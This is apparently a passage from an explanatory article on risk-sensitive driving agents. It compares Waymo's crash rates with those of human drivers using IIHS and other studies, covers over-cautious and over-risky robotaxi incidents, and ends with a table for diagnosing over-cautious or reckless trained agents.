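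In *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead scored people's driving for habits such as speeding and overtaking, and converted the score into a setting for the entropic risk measure. When they showed 27 people an aggressive and a conservative simulated driver, 26 identified the aggressive one. This is good evidence that the setting changes driving style in a way people recognise, but it doesn't establish which style is right.

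More recent work covers how safe people feel as well as how they drive. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) estimates how people's sense of danger changes during an event, and checks the estimates against continuous ratings from 25 people in a simulator. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) trains an agent with a safety limit based on the user's attitude to risk and the density of traffic. Passengers' preferences are a doubtful basis for that limit, since people outside the car share the danger.

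A model of a competent driver avoids some of these problems. Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD simulates how a careful person updates their beliefs about other road users and chooses when to brake or swerve. It can also slow down early to avoid a conflict, whereas many older models react only at the last moment. The preprint *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025) compared the model with findings about human behaviour in three situations: a car ahead that brakes, an oncoming car that drifts across, and a car that fails to give way.

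The code is available for research, so a designer can run a model like this through the same scenarios as the agent and add its result to the plot of harm against speed. An agent that is slower than the model and no safer is probably over-cautious. However, Waymo helped build the standard it uses to judge its own cars, and a model that fits three kinds of conflict may not fit others.

### What road data can add

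Crash records from driverless taxis cover more real traffic than any experiment can. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. The driverless cars covered about 50 million miles. The study counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

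| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hit the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The cyclist figure is based on only three crashes, so it is compatible with anything from about a third of the human rate to almost four times that rate. Waymo's own figures up to June 2026 cover 271 million miles and include 9 injury crashes involving cyclists, compared with 65 expected from its human benchmark. The latest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. It found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than with human drivers (interval 87% to 99%), and no type of crash that was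 significantly more common.

The types of crashes also give a clue about driving style, because a car that brakes abruptly and unnecessarily should be hit from behind more often. Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human drivers, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. The reductions in other types of crash were larger, but we would expect that even if the cars braked only when necessary, because a driver has little control over the car behind.

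*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, so it could include every American operator. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit by one. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Jang warns that abrupt braking would make this comparison look too favourable, but found no sign of it. The driverless cars were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human drivers. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, they were stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human drivers. They may have been waiting sensibly or blocking the road, and we can't tell which from the crash types alone.

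These comparisons are imperfect measures of safety. Teoh and colleagues note that nearly half of the Waymo cars in their sample were empty, so there were fewer people to injure, and that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

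Crash rates also miss most over-caution. *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two motionless Waymo cars at an intersection before calling the police. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) notes that the IIHS comparison leaves out cars that block emergency vehicles or park in bike lanes. A parked taxi that delays an ambulance may do serious harm without a collision.

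The same fleet can also take too much risk. In November 2026, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways after several incidents. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in one of them, a car tried to drive past a rolling police road block. Waymo then recalled its cars because of problems with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where a person directs the traffic. The usual rules don't apply in either situation, and a car that isn't sure what is happening should slow down.

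Road data can't yet show whether risk-sensitive reinforcement learning works. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) mentions "reinforcement learning during training", and Waymo (2026) says such techniques need simulation in which other traffic reacts to the car. These statements confirm that reinforcement learning plays some part, but not how much of the cars' behaviour comes from it or whether the training gives extra weight to bad outcomes. A low crash rate could equally come from better sensors, hand-written rules or careful choice of routes.

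### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| No crashes, but few finished journeys | The agent has learned to stand still, through too large a crash penalty or blindness to success | Count time-outs separately; compare the return with that of a parked car |
| High average speed, but few finished journeys | The agent crashes before the slow part of the route | Compare speeds over the same stretch of road |
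| Fewer crashes, but the same speed everywhere | Uniform slowness, or no usable signal of danger | Compare with a policy slowed by a constant amount |
| Slows for harmless novelties but not for familiar hazards | The agent treats disagreement between its models as danger | Vary uncertainty and danger separately |
| Keeps well away from a hazard that is no longer a threat | Caution left over from random exploration, or too few attempts after early bad luck | Retrain with less exploration; collect more data on the option it avoids |
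| Good CVaR in training, but bad crashes in tests | The critic is wrong, or the training method overestimates CVaR | Run thousands of complete journeys and average the worst |
| Fewer frontal crashes, but more impacts from behind | Late or abrupt braking | Record deceleration and which vehicle hit the other |
| Careful in one training run and reckless in the next | Unstable training | Train at least five agents; report the worst |
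| Careful in the simulator but too fast in the real car | The agent's models agree on probabilities that are wrong on real roads | Start again at low speed; estimate uncertainty from real journeys alone |
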